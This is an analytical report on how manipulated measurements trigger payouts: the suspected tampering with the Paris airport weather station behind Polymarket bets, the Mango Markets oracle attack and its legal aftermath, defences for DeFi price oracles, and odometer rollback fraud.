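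The contracts for the two days attracted roughly $1.4 million in combined bets. Each drew more than twice the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader bet $119 that 18°C would not be the high on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398.

Those two figures add up to $21,517, so if each winning share paid $1, the trader had paid about half a cent per share. That price implied roughly a 1 in 180 chance that the high would be anything other than 18°C, so other traders evidently thought the day's high was already settled.

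Reports of the winnings on 6 April vary. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes a user with an account less than a month old who staked $735 and won nearly $14,000, while Mealha reports a profit of almost €30,000.

The betting was suspicious in other ways too. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the $119 bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause. But none of this ties a bettor to the thermometer. Long shots sometimes win, and plenty of honest users have new accounts. A person following the live readings could also have bought shares once the temperature started to climb, without knowing the cause. Some of the unusual volume of bets may also have come from people reacting to the jump.

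### How outsiders noticed

Members of Infoclimat, a French non-profit association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first jump and then the second. On a French weather forum, prediction market traders and independent meteorologists questioned the readings and the results of the contracts. Some of the traders presumably had money at stake, which gave them reason to look closely but also to complain about any result that went against them. The weather enthusiasts had no obvious financial interest in the results.

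Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist, also reported the readings to the agency. His company certifies data for parametric insurance and has clients at the airport, so he was already watching the station closely. He told Insurance Journal that this was why he spotted the problem so quickly. Parametric insurance and the betting contracts relied on the same station, but the insurance business was paying someone to check the readings.

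The most useful check was a comparison with other stations. Hallali told DL News that the jump was absent from "every neighbouring observation", and Bubblemaps also found that no other station in the area had recorded it. Weather can change quickly in one place, but a 5°C rise on a spring evening that no nearby station recorded is hard to explain. Two such jumps in nine days, each just before a bet settled, are even harder to explain.

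The fall in humidity is more ambiguous. Weather stations usually report relative humidity, which falls when air warms without gaining moisture. The drop therefore makes a simple thermometer fault less likely, because the air around the sensors seems to have changed, but it doesn't show whether the cause was natural. At Shrigonda in India, readings from the station's other sensors were inconsistent with the rain gauge's, which exposed the tampering. In Paris, the humidity reading would have been consistent with the thermometer's even if somebody had warmed the air deliberately, so only a station further away could serve as an independent check.

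People noticed the Paris readings far sooner than the damaged rain gauges in Colorado and Kansas, partly because everyone knew which station settled the bets and could look up its data. It also helped that the people who lost money on the Paris bets were active traders who understood the contract.

Infoclimat's members had flagged the reading of 6 April, but Polymarket still used the same station to settle the contract nine days later, which led to a second payout. The members could report a strange temperature to Météo-France, which had no role in the bets. Polymarket could have changed the source or held back the result, but it did neither until after the second jump.

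### Suspicion, proof and payment

Météo-France examined the sensor data and sent technicians to inspect the station. It then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that it had acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the data. These findings are the strongest public evidence of tampering, because they come from people who looked at the equipment and have no stake in the bets. But Météo-France has not said what the technicians found, and its spokesperson declined to answer further questions.

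The claim that somebody used a hair dryer, the best-known detail of the case, is speculation. Infoclimat's members suggested it on their forum, and traders joked about it on the chat service Discord. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exact cause is unconfirmed, and Mealha calls the story an unverified online rumour.

The kind of tampering, if any, is also unclear. Someone could have warmed the air beside the sensor, which would corrupt the quantity being measured, or interfered with the sensor itself, which would corrupt the instrument. The wording of the complaint might suggest computer hacking, and the French gambling regulator later wrote that sensors "may have been hacked". Météo-France's mention of physical findings suggests otherwise, but it isn't conclusive.

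The cybercrime unit of the Paris public prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement from the gambling regulator ANJ. In July, Polymarket said it was talking to the unit. By early December 2026, no reliable source had reported an arrest, a charge or a court finding. Based on the public evidence, somebody probably tampered with the station, but nobody has shown who did it or that any of the winning traders were involved.

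The winners kept their money. Mealha reports that Polymarket did not cancel the contracts or refund the losing bets, although it had suspended the settlement of other bets in the past while it clarified the rules. A 2026 client alert from the law firm King & Spalding also describes the Paris bets as paid out. From 19 April, the Paris contracts used the weather station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city.

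One argument for paying is that traders bought shares on the understanding that the published reading would decide the bet. Another is that a platform that can overrule its source afterwards becomes a source itself, and people would dispute its decisions. But a rule that makes payment final before anyone can inspect the station rewards tampering even when people detect it the same evening. A short delay before the payout, with a stated procedure for suspect data, would have kept most of the certainty for traders. Recovering the money later is harder, because these platforms' decentralised design makes it difficult to freeze funds even if investigators identify a suspicious trader.

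A crop insurer loses money when it pays on a false reading, so it has a direct reason to investigate. Polymarket takes no position in its markets, so a false reading moves money from one group of its users to another. Polymarket still has to protect its reputation, because traders who think a contract is rigged will presumably stop buying it, but that pressure is slower and weaker than a loss on each false claim.

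Changing stations removed a suspect sensor but left the design of the contract the same. If the new contracts use the Le Bourget reading in the same way, they still depend on one high reading from one station. Requiring readings from two airports to roughly agree would have been a bigger improvement, since a person would then have to tamper with both on the same evening. But two airports near the same city can record different highs without any tampering, so the contract would also need a rule for when they disagree.

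### A map and a news report

The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, publishes maps of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket users had bet on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. In mid-November, the institute's map briefly showed a Russian advance into the city centre, although there was no evidence of one. The advance disappeared from the map after the bet closed. The institute said the edit was unauthorised.

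The edit changed the record without involving any instrument, and the front line stayed where it was. The institute disowned the edit, so it was probably not an honest misjudgement by its analysts. The timing makes the bet an obvious possible motive, but timing alone does not prove that the person who made the edit stood to gain from it. A Polymarket user also accused the institute of fraud, saying that its maps did not reflect how far Russian forces had really advanced.

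In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, became the source for settling a bet on an Iranian missile strike. He said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. The users had allegedly placed large bets and sent him threats. Fabian refused and reported the threats to the police. Polymarket condemned the behaviour and banned the users. Insurance Journal also mentions Fabian's complaint in its account of the Paris case.

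Fabian did not change his report, so this was at most attempted tampering. One reporter's willingness to put up with threats protected the measurement, and nobody designing a payout rule should count on that. The pressure could also do damage even if it failed. Journalists correct stories and mapmakers redraw lines when better information arrives. Once money depends on the wording, an honest correction looks like a favour to one side, and an editor may hesitate to make it.

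### Publishers who never agreed to the role

Météo-France measures temperatures at Charles de Gaulle for aviation and forecasting, the institute maps a war to inform the public, and Fabian was reporting the news. There is no sign that any of them agreed to settle bets. DeepState, a Ukrainian group with its own map of the front line, accused Polymarket of improperly using its maps and data for betting. Publishers can do little to prevent such use, because anyone can write a contract that refers to public information. Météo-France could make its readings less useful to bettors by delaying them, but pilots need them immediately.

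Publishers choose how well to protect their data based on the uses they know about. "Weather stations are designed to measure the atmosphere, not to resist deliberate interference," Hallali told DL News. That design was reasonable when nobody could profit from a false temperature. A betting contract can make a false reading worth thousands of dollars overnight, and the station's existing security is then too weak. The people who run the station may not know that the contract exists.

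The publisher's normal tolerance for error can also cause trouble. A weather service can mark a reading as doubtful and replace it later, and an institute can remove a mistaken edit the next day, with little harm to most readers. But these corrections come too late for a contract that has already paid. Data that are accurate enough over a month may therefore be a poor basis for a payment that depends on a single evening's reading.

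Tampering can also harm the people the data are meant for. Air traffic controllers use the airport's weather readings to choose runways and set the spacing between aircraft, and crews rely on them for take-offs and landings. Hallali warned that a mistake in the data "can be dangerous". There are no reports that the April readings affected a flight, but the possible harm to passengers is far more serious than the money at stake in the bets, and it would not fall on the traders or the platform. Météo-France also had to inspect the station and deal with the police over a contract from which it earned nothing.

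An agreement with the publisher would help with some of this. For example, it could require the publisher to warn the platform about suspect readings and the platform to pay for better protection. But the readings would still need to be checked. In Colorado, the US government ran both the insurance and the rainfall data, and people still made money by tampering.

### What platforms and regulators changed in 2026

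Polymarket moved the Paris contracts to Le Bourget, but otherwise it mostly responded by watching its users more closely. ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026) reports that the company was increasing its internal monitoring after police arrested an American soldier. The soldier had allegedly used secret information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. In August, the company said it had referred more than 100 cases to law enforcement.

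Monitoring bets is useful against tampering, but it can't identify tampering by itself. In the trading data, a large and unlikely win by a little-known account can come from someone who tampered with a thermometer to produce a false reading, or from someone who knew early about a real event, as the soldier allegedly did. To tell these apart, the platform also has to check whether the reading was true. It could use suspicious bets to choose which readings to check first, much as odd insurance claims led American investigators to the weather office in Colorado.

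The strongest official response came from France. On 16 July 2026, the president of the gambling regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reports that the regulator was concerned about heavy gambling losses and the possible manipulation of some bets. The regulator's own statement gives a narrower legal basis. Polymarket had no licence to offer gambling in France, and its homepage displayed live odds, which the regulator treated as advertising for an illegal service. Such advertising is a criminal offence in France, punishable by a €100,000 fine.

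The regulator, ANJ, had been concerned about Polymarket since November 2024, well before the thermometer case. Polymarket had blocked payments from France after an earlier warning, but ANJ says people got around the restriction. The site had 205,057 unique visitors from France in June 2026. In its statement, ANJ cites the Paris weather bets as an example of apparently rigged betting and as evidence that Polymarket did not verify the identities of its French and European users.

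Identity checks would make it easier to find out who had profited from tampering, and might deter people who expect an investigation, but they would not make a thermometer harder to tamper with. In Colorado, agents could at least start from the names on the insurance policies. The traders who won the Paris bets used pseudonyms, and one deleted their account within days.

Polymarket replied that it had blocked trading from France since November 2024 and that the new order affected people who visited the site only for information. 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that the company announced a legal challenge in August, and that people could still get around the block by technical means. No ruling had been reported by early December.

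Other countries also acted mainly on gambling grounds. Spain blocked the site in May 2026 because it had no licence, and South Korea followed in August. In the United States, dozens of states have gone to court to have prediction markets regulated as gambling, while the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has taken a lighter approach, according to NPR. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the commission does not regulate. Licences and blocks determine who may bet, but they don't require a platform to ask a publisher's permission, or to use a second station, before it settles a contract on the publisher's data.

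## The Mango Markets price oracle

The temperature contracts in Paris could pay out only what traders had staked on them, but a lending platform that relies on a false price can lose everything its users have deposited. Mango Markets, where people traded and borrowed cryptocurrency, lost more than $100 million this way on 11 October 2022. The trader Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO, and used the higher price to borrow other users' money. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. The trial judge threw out the verdict in May 2025, partly because Mango's software had measured the collateral itself and Eisenberg had made no false statements to the platform.

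### Lending against a measured price

A bank usually checks who a borrower is and can sue if the borrower doesn't repay. A lending protocol, which is a smart contract that pools some users' deposits and lends them to others, can do neither. As *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) points out, the protocol has no means of enforcing repayment, so any debt that the collateral does not cover is a loss for the pool. ("DeFi" is short for decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run on smart contracts instead of through banks and brokers.)

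The protocol therefore requires a borrower to deposit collateral, tokens worth more than the loan, which the borrower gets back after repaying. If the tokens lose too much value, other users can pay off the debt and take them at a discount. As long as the collateral is worth more than the debt, it hardly matters who the borrower is or whether they mean to repay.

The lending contract relies on a price oracle for the value of the collateral. The loan is a payout trigger because the contract releases money when the measured value is high enough, and nobody assesses the borrower.

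Suppose a protocol lends up to 75 cents for each dollar of collateral. A borrower who deposits 1,000 tokens priced at $2 can take out $1,500. If the oracle is out of date and the tokens really sell for $1.20, the collateral is worth only $1,200, and a borrower who walks away leaves the depositors $300 short. In general, if the protocol lends a share λ of the oracle's price P̂, and the tokens would really fetch P, the possible loss on each token is

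λP̂ − P

whenever that number is positive. At a share of 75 percent, depositors are at risk once the oracle's price is more than a third too high. Smaller errors use up the safety margin but don't cost the depositors anything.

The formula gives the same loss whether the price is wrong by accident or by design. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), which models how oracle errors turn into losses for depositors, scores latency and manipulation separately. Latency means that the price was right earlier but the market has since moved. The distinction matters because some of the usual protections against manipulation make the reported price follow the market more slowly, which adds to the latency.

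### What happened on 11 October 2022

The district court's opinion of May 2025 outlines the events. Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three outside exchanges. Eisenberg funded two accounts on Mango with about $5 million each and used them to take opposite sides of a trade in contracts that tracked the price of MNGO. He also bought MNGO on the exchanges that the oracle followed. The price there rose, the oracle passed the average on to Mango, and Mango's software raised the value of his position. In about half an hour he withdrew more than $100 million in other cryptocurrencies. An exchange froze his account hours later.

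DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy" and puts the amount he obtained at about $110 million. The money came from the platform's other users and was about 11 times what he had deposited in the two accounts.

The three exchanges reported prices at which people had really traded, the oracle averaged them correctly, and the lending software followed its rules. Oracle providers treat this as a separate problem from a faulty oracle. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* uses "oracle exploit" for cases where the oracle reports inaccurate data. At Mango, the data were accurate and the market itself was distorted, as with the landowner who dries out the soil before a carbon measurement. Chainlink sells price oracles, so it has a commercial reason to draw this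 distinction. But the distinction is sound, because a more secure oracle would have delivered the same inflated price.

The price was nevertheless wrong for Mango's purpose. A lender needs to know how much it could get by selling the collateral, and nobody could have sold Eisenberg's position for $110 million that evening. The last traded price is a good guide for a token that thousands of people trade all day, but a poor one for a large holding of a token that few people want, particularly if the borrower has been the main buyer.

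### Why three exchanges were not independent checks

Taking the price from three exchanges protects a lender when one exchange goes offline, publishes a typing error or suffers a break-in, because the other two will usually be unaffected. It does not protect against someone who buys enough of the token on all three at once to raise each price, because the average rises too. Eisenberg did not need to interfere with anybody's systems to do this, and a trader can reach every exchange from one desk, whereas the Colorado ranchers had to drive between their rain gauges.

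The amount of trading behind each price mattered more than the number of exchanges. A large purchase hardly moves a token's price when many people are ready to sell near it, but when trading is thin, the buyer soon runs out of sellers at that price and has to pay more. Combining three thinly traded markets adds only slightly to the number of sellers available. *Vault as a credit instrument* draws here on a 2020 analysis by Angeris and Chitra, which relates an oracle's resistance to manipulation to the depth of the market and the cost of moving the price, and sets out formal conditions under which manipulation would cost more than it could earn.

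Prices on different exchanges are also linked. If a token costs more on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the cheaper exchange and sell it on the other until the gap closes. This normally stops the price on any one exchange from straying far from the rest, but it also means that the prices on three exchanges are never entirely separate measurements. It does little about a price that is too high everywhere, which comes down only when enough holders sell. For a thinly traded token, that can easily take longer than half an hour.

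A useful second measurement would have covered something other than the current price. Mango could have compared the price with the previous week's, checked how many tokens buyers would take at the new price, or compared the size of the loans with the total value of all MNGO in circulation before the rise. None of these checks would be conclusive, because small tokens sometimes multiply in value for legitimate reasons. A lender that treats every rise as fraud will also turn away good borrowers. But a sudden rise and a very large withdrawal at the same time would have been worth a person's attention.

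### The dispute over fraud

The jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian of the federal court in Manhattan vacated the two commodities convictions and, for very different reasons, acquitted him of wire fraud.

The judge vacated the commodities convictions because of venue, the rule that a US criminal trial must take place where the crime did. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found that prosecutors had not shown a sufficient connection to New York. This finding has no bearing on whether he manipulated the market. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department then had to decide whether to prosecute him again on those two charges. The law firm summary by Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail (2025), *Mango Markets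 Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, also gives venue as the reason, but its title is misleading because the trial judge, not an appeal court, made the ruling.

The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud on the merits, because the crime requires a lie of some kind and the judge found none. The prosecutors argued that by pressing Mango's "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. On repayment, the judge answered that Mango had no terms of service and that there was no evidence that using its borrow function created any obligation. He wrote that the button could as well have read "access collateral". On the collateral, he agreed with Eisenberg that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral", so Eisenberg had made no false representation.

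Mango was open to anyone and, like a parametric policy, paid out based on a measurement instead of a form that somebody fills in. Its design therefore left out the borrower's statement, which is where a lie would normally appear. The weak point in the judge's reasoning is the phrase "actual value", because Mango measured a price that Eisenberg's own purchases had raised minutes before, and it is hard to call that an actual value. But distorting a price is not obviously the same as making a false statement, which is largely why the law on market manipulation exists.

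Prosecutors appealed and filed their argument with the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, on 22 December 2025. They can appeal this acquittal because the jury had already convicted, so the higher court could restore the verdict without a second trial. They argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They also say that the judge overlooked Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a "health ratio", a measure of collateral against debt, above zero until they had repaid. They add that fraud does not require a written contract, and that Mango's software was not fundamentally different from the programs banks use to approve loans. People controlled it and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's withdrawals.

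The user guide is a good answer to the finding that borrowers had no obligations, but it less clearly answers the point about measurement. A bank's software approves a loan partly because of what the applicant has entered, so a false entry helps obtain the money. Mango's software released the money because of a price, and would have done so whatever Eisenberg had promised. The prosecutors need the court to accept that a promise to repay still affected a program that never checked for one, or mattered to the people who had set it up and deposited their money. No ruling from the Second Circuit had appeared by early December 2026.

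The ruling supports only a narrow version of "code is law", the idea that people may do anything a blockchain program allows, though DL News describes the acquittal as a rare courtroom victory for that idea. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered what Mango's software permitted only for conduct on Mango, and judged the purchases on outside exchanges by their effect on the wider market. People who traded MNGO on those exchanges had not accepted Mango's rules, though Mango's users may have.

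### Averaging over time

Lenders cannot count on the courts to recover their money, so most of their protection has to come from the design of the oracle and the loan. The most widely used safeguard is the time-weighted average price. The oracle keeps a running total, C, of the price multiplied by the time for which it lasted. The average between times t₀ and t₁ is then

(C₁ − C₀) ÷ (t₁ − t₀)

For example, a token might trade at $2 for hours, jump to $3 for a minute when one honest buyer places a large order, and then return to $2. A lender that used the price during that minute would value the token at $3, while a lender that used the average over a 30-minute window would value it at about $2.03 (29 minutes at $2 plus one minute at $3, divided by 30).

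The drawback of averaging appears when the price changes for good. Suppose bad news about the same token sends it from $2 to $1.20, where it stays. Ten minutes later, the window contains 20 minutes at $2 and ten at $1.20, so the average is $1.73. A protocol that lends 75 percent of the average would lend $1.30 against a token worth $1.20.

| Minutes since the fall | Market price | 30-minute average | Most it will lend per token |
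|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.20 | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| 10 | $1.20 | $1.73 | $1.30 |
| 20 | $1.20 | $1.47 | $1.10 |
| 30 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.90 |

For the first 15 minutes, the protocol will lend more on each token than the token is worth, so depositors can lose money even without tampering. The lender has created this form of basis risk by trying to prevent manipulation. A shorter window would catch up sooner but give brief jumps more weight.

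Averaging works particularly well against manipulation that uses flash loans. A flash loan is taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, so it needs no collateral, and people with little money of their own can borrow a great deal. But they can't use it to hold a price up for half an hour, because they have to repay it within that transaction. Blockport's *DeFi hacks dip but one bug drained $128M on six chains* reports that flash loan attacks fell from 54 percent of DeFi losses in 2020 to under 1 percent in 2025, and gives some of the credit to time-weighted averages and external price feeds. The drop is consistent with how averaging works, but developers adopted several protections over the same years, so the figures can't show how much averaging contributed.

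A person with enough money of their own is harder to stop because they can keep buying. Research has found limits to averaging prices over time as a defense. *ACon²* (2022), a paper on combining price sources, attributes an attack on the lending protocol Inverse Finance to an averaging window that was too short. It also cites work showing that long windows offer less protection than they seem to, since the cost of manipulation falls if miners, who add transactions to some blockchains, cooperate with the manipulator. *Ormer* (2024) argues that average prices remain open to manipulation and that the long windows developers choose in response leave the price out of date.

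*Ormer* estimates the median price over the window instead of the average. The median is the middle value when the prices are in order, so the one-minute jump to $3 would not affect it. But a median on its own also lags behind price changes. In the example, it would stay at $2 until the lower price had lasted for half the window, and then drop to $1.20 at once. To reduce this delay, the paper combines estimates from windows of different lengths. It also stores the data in a compact form, because storage on a blockchain is expensive.

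A lender can also avoid much of the trade-off by using the lower of the current price and the average. In the example, it would have valued the token at $1.20 as soon as the price fell, and at $2 during the one-minute jump. This shifts the risk to borrowers, because a brief, meaningless dip would count in full and could lead to the sale of an honest borrower's collateral.

### Medians, limits, caps and delays

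Oracles can take a median across sources as well as over time. If four exchanges report $1.99, $2.00, $2.00 and $2.01 and a fifth reports $20 because of a misplaced decimal point, the average is $5.60 but the median is still $2.00. This works only while most of the sources are right. With three exchanges, two false prices are enough to distort the median, so it would not have helped Mango against a trader who was buying on all three.

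The tokens that most need several good price sources are the least likely to have them. *ACon²* notes that the companies that run Chainlink's price feeds have little reason to cover minor tokens, and that the Inverse Finance attack involved a token for which Chainlink had no feed. A median also doesn't show how far apart the sources are. An oracle could report the spread between high and low prices as a warning, but *ACon²* points out that the spread is easier to manipulate than the median. Somebody could then set off false alarms to shut the service down.

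Limits on sudden price moves have the same weakness. Under such a rule, the protocol pauses new loans or rejects the new price if it has moved by more than, say, 20 percent in a few minutes. This would probably have interrupted the withdrawals from Mango. But a real crash also exceeds the limit, and that is when a lender most needs the right price. If the protocol keeps using the old price, it goes on lending against collateral that has lost its value. Pausing new loans while still allowing repayments is safer, but it shuts out honest borrowers whenever prices are volatile, as cryptocurrency prices often are.

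A cap on lending limits losses even when the price is wrong. If a protocol lends no more than $200,000 in total against a certain token, a false price for that token can cost depositors at most $200,000. The cap should reflect how much of the token the lender could actually sell. It also reduces the platform's business, since people who hold small tokens can borrow less against them. A platform may be especially reluctant to limit borrowing against its own token, such as Mango's MNGO, because being able to borrow against a token makes it more attractive to hold. But a platform's own token is poor collateral, because its value is likely to fall when the platform is in trouble and needs it to cover losses.

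Delaying withdrawals gives people time to check them. The money left Mango in about half an hour and the exchange froze Eisenberg's account within hours, so with a one-day hold on very large withdrawals, the money would still have been on Mango when people began to act. Delays would also hurt honest users, because many of them borrow to trade immediately, and depositors who fear for a platform want to withdraw at once.

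A delay also requires somebody with the power to cancel a withdrawal, which gives attackers a reason to steal that power. In April 2026 the trading platform Drift lost about $285 million to North Korean hackers who had spent six months gaining the trust of people there, according to altFINS's *DeFi Hacks 2026*. The hackers obtained administrative access, introduced a fake asset, manipulated its price and used it as collateral for real funds.

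Combining several safeguards should work better than any one of them. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) proposes protections at each stage between the data source and the lending contract, including secure hardware at the source to show that the data are authentic. In the paper's experiments, the attacks shifted the price by 55.56 percent without these protections and by less than 5 percent with them. If a protocol lends 75 percent of the collateral's value, an upward error of 55.56 percent would let a borrower take $1.17 for each dollar of collateral, and the protocol would lose money if the borrower didn't repay. With an upward error of 5 percent, the borrower could take only 79 cents, which the collateral would cover.

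Those results come from the researchers' own experiments, and a real market could behave differently. The secure hardware would also have made little difference at Mango, because it can confirm that an exchange's price reached the lender unaltered, which was already true there.

### The record since Mango

There is no authoritative count of money lost to oracle manipulation. The closest figure comes from Crypto News Navigator, which reported in early 2026 that 13 price manipulation incidents had caused $65 million in losses over the previous year. That is an average of $5 million each, and the total is well below what Mango lost in one evening. The security company DeepStrike cites total DeFi losses of $680 million in 2025, down from $2.62 billion in 2022, using data from Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws. Price manipulation would then account for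 roughly a tenth of DeFi losses, although the two figures come from different sources and cover slightly different periods.

The answer depends heavily on how people classify each case. DefiLlama, an incident database, lists an $8.7 million loss on 27 August 2026 as oracle manipulation and a $920,000 loss two days earlier as market manipulation. Under Chainlink's definition, Mango would also be market manipulation. Whether to count Drift affects the total much more, because Drift alone lost more than four times the $65 million. A manipulated price was part of that theft, but the hackers could introduce their fake asset only because they had stolen administrative access.

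Attackers seem to have moved from oracles to other weaknesses. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes peer-reviewed research in which errors in the protocols' own logic now account for 55 percent of flash loan losses. The larger sums increasingly go to people who steal passwords and keys. According to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, the first half of 2026 had more crypto hacks than any earlier six-month period, but most of the money was stolen in two attacks linked to North Korea, on Drift and another platform, KelpDAO.

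This is encouraging about flash loans but less relevant to Mango. Eisenberg funded his accounts with about $10 million rather than a flash loan, so a count of flash loan attacks would leave him out. Lenders have continued to accept thinly traded tokens as collateral and to lose money on them. YieldBlox, a lending protocol, lost nearly $11 million to oracle manipulation in early 2026 and recovered $7.2 million of it, according to MEXC (2026). The DefiLlama entry for 27 August is Moonwell, a lending protocol that had lost money because of flawed price data before. This time, someone manipulated the price of a token called MAMO and borrowed bitcoin-backed tokens, ether and dollar-linked coins against it. Estimates of the loss ran from $8.7 million to more than $9 million, according to Whale Alert's *Moonwell DeFi lending protocol exploited for about $9 million* (2026).

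Some attackers still tamper with the oracle's report rather than the market. At Hydration, another DeFi platform, someone forged a price update that made a small amount of collateral appear to be worth billions of dollars, then took about $2.23 million, as White recounts in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. Secure data delivery is the right protection against forgery, but it would not have prevented the Mango attack.

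The closest repeat of Mango happened in September 2026 at Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how one account borrowed about $3.5 million against NSTR, Nostra's own token, after a price from a new market with very little trading apparently reached the oracle. The oracle blended this price with an accurate one, although the two were thousands of times apart, and the result was about 8,306 times too high. One independent estimate put the collateral's true value at $421. At the inflated price it was worth about $3.5 million, which matches the size of the loan.

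A rule that rejected prices so far apart would have protected Nostra, but a median would not, because the median of two prices is their average. A cap would also have worked. Outside trackers valued all the NSTR in circulation at about $550,000 that morning, less than a sixth of what the protocol lent to a single account. Nostra also had warnings. In March 2025 it had stopped lending against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and had admitted that it had no second source to fall back on. Pragma, which supplied the oracle, says it had told Nostra that the NSTR price feed was high-risk.

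## Odometer fraud and mileage registers

A cryptocurrency's price can legitimately rise or fall, so a lender may struggle to tell a manipulated price from a real one, whereas a car's odometer reading should only rise. If somebody turns it back, anyone who has an earlier, higher reading can see that something is wrong. Belgium's national register, Car-Pass, uses this principle to detect fraud by collecting readings from garages, inspection stations and manufacturers throughout a car's life. Odometer fraud in Belgium has fallen from an estimated 60,000 cases a year to about 1,500 detected by the register. The register works less well for imported cars, and it would not reveal an odometer that had overcounted the distance driven since the car was new, as a 2025 lawsuit alleges of Teslas.

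### What depends on the mileage

A new car's warranty usually ends at a fixed age or mileage, whichever comes first. Tesla's basic warranty ends at four years or 50,000 miles, according to *Tesla Lawsuit Alleges Automaker Manipulates Odometer Readings to Avoid Warranty Obligations*. A mechanic still has to confirm that a part is defective, but the cut-off is automatic. It works like a payout trigger in reverse, because the manufacturer stops paying once the measurement passes the limit.

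Lease charges are automatic too. A lease typically sets a mileage allowance and charges the driver for each mile above it. With an allowance of 30,000 miles and a charge of 25 cents a mile, for example, a driver who returns the car at 34,000 miles owes $1,000. Per-mile insurance charges a base premium plus a few cents for each mile driven. Some insurers measure the distance with their own device, so their charges depend less on the odometer.

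The resale price depends on the judgement of a buyer, who can look at the pedals and seats, pay a mechanic for an inspection, or walk away. But few people can tell by looking whether a car has done 90,000 km or 170,000 km, so a false reading still raises the price. According to Car-Pass' *Annual Report* for 2025, people generally turn the odometer back just before they sell the car.

Sellers, leasing customers and drivers who pay by the mile all gain from a low odometer reading, and they have unsupervised access to the odometer for years. Because the reading is cumulative, a single change can remove years of driving. The Colorado ranchers, by contrast, had to keep interfering with rain gauges all season because each day's rain counted separately.

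### How common rollback is

The most quoted American estimate of odometer fraud dates from July 2002, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put it at more than 450,000 cases a year, according to The Auto Channel's *Odometer Fraud is Pervasive, Costly to American Consumers, NHTSA Research Study Concludes* (2002). The agency's researchers took a nationally representative sample of 10,000 vehicles and searched a database of vehicle histories for any with an odometer reading lower than an earlier one. They estimated a 3.47 percent chance of odometer rollback in a vehicle's first 11 years, with a confidence range of 2.68 to 4.26 percent.

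This method is sound, but it can't find a rollback unless somebody had already recorded a higher reading, and a typing error in the database can look like fraud. The larger problem is how people have since used the result. NHTSA's archived page *Odometer Fraud* gives the year 2002 and a cost to buyers of more than $1 billion a year. NHTSA's current page repeats the 450,000 figure without a date, so it reads like a description of today's market.

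The newest US figures come from Carfax, which sells vehicle histories. It estimates that more than 2.14 million vehicles on US roads have rolled-back odometers, according to Collision Repair Magazine's *Rollbacks*. That is 18 percent more than in 2021 and 82,000 more than in 2023. Carfax estimates that buyers of these vehicles lose an average of $4,000 in value, not counting unexpected repairs.

The Carfax total covers all the affected cars on the road, whereas NHTSA estimated new cases each year. The two numbers are compatible, since 450,000 rollbacks a year would put about 2.14 million affected cars on the road at any time if each stayed in use for a little under five years afterward. This doesn't confirm either number. Carfax earns money when buyers worry about mileage, and its total can grow simply because it has collected more records in which to find a discrepancy.

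European estimates are even less certain. Bareckas (2025), in *How fake mileage readings are costing Europe billions*, cites a 2018 European Parliament estimate that odometer fraud costs the EU between €1.31 billion and €8.77 billion a year. The upper figure is almost seven times the lower one. Bareckas writes for carVertical, another seller of vehicle histories, which has also published its own cost estimates.

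Belgium is the best place to test a figure from such a company because it also has a national count. The Brussels Times' promoted article *Belgium keeps 8th spot in Europe's used car market transparency index* reports that 2.1 percent of the Belgian vehicles carVertical checked had false mileage. Car-Pass found fraud in 0.12 percent of domestic sales and 0.50 percent of imports in 2025. Both companies could be reporting their own data correctly, because people are more likely to pay for a check on a car they already doubt. A commercial history may also include a rollback from many years and several owners ago, while Car-Pass counts new cases at the time of sale. The 2.1 percent therefore describes the cars carVertical's customers checked, not the whole Belgian market.

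Odometer fraud continued after carmakers switched from mechanical to digital odometers. Antich reported Carfax data showing 57 percent more vehicles with rolled-back odometers over four years in the 2000s, when digital displays were already common. Turpen (2025), in *Odometer Fraud Is Getting More Commonplace, Thanks to Electronics*, argues that the switch made the problem worse. That may be right, but the estimate of 450,000 cited in the column dates from 2002, so it can't show an increase since then. Carfax's growing database could also explain part of the 57 percent. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a digital display alone does not protect against rollbacks.

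### How Car-Pass collects readings

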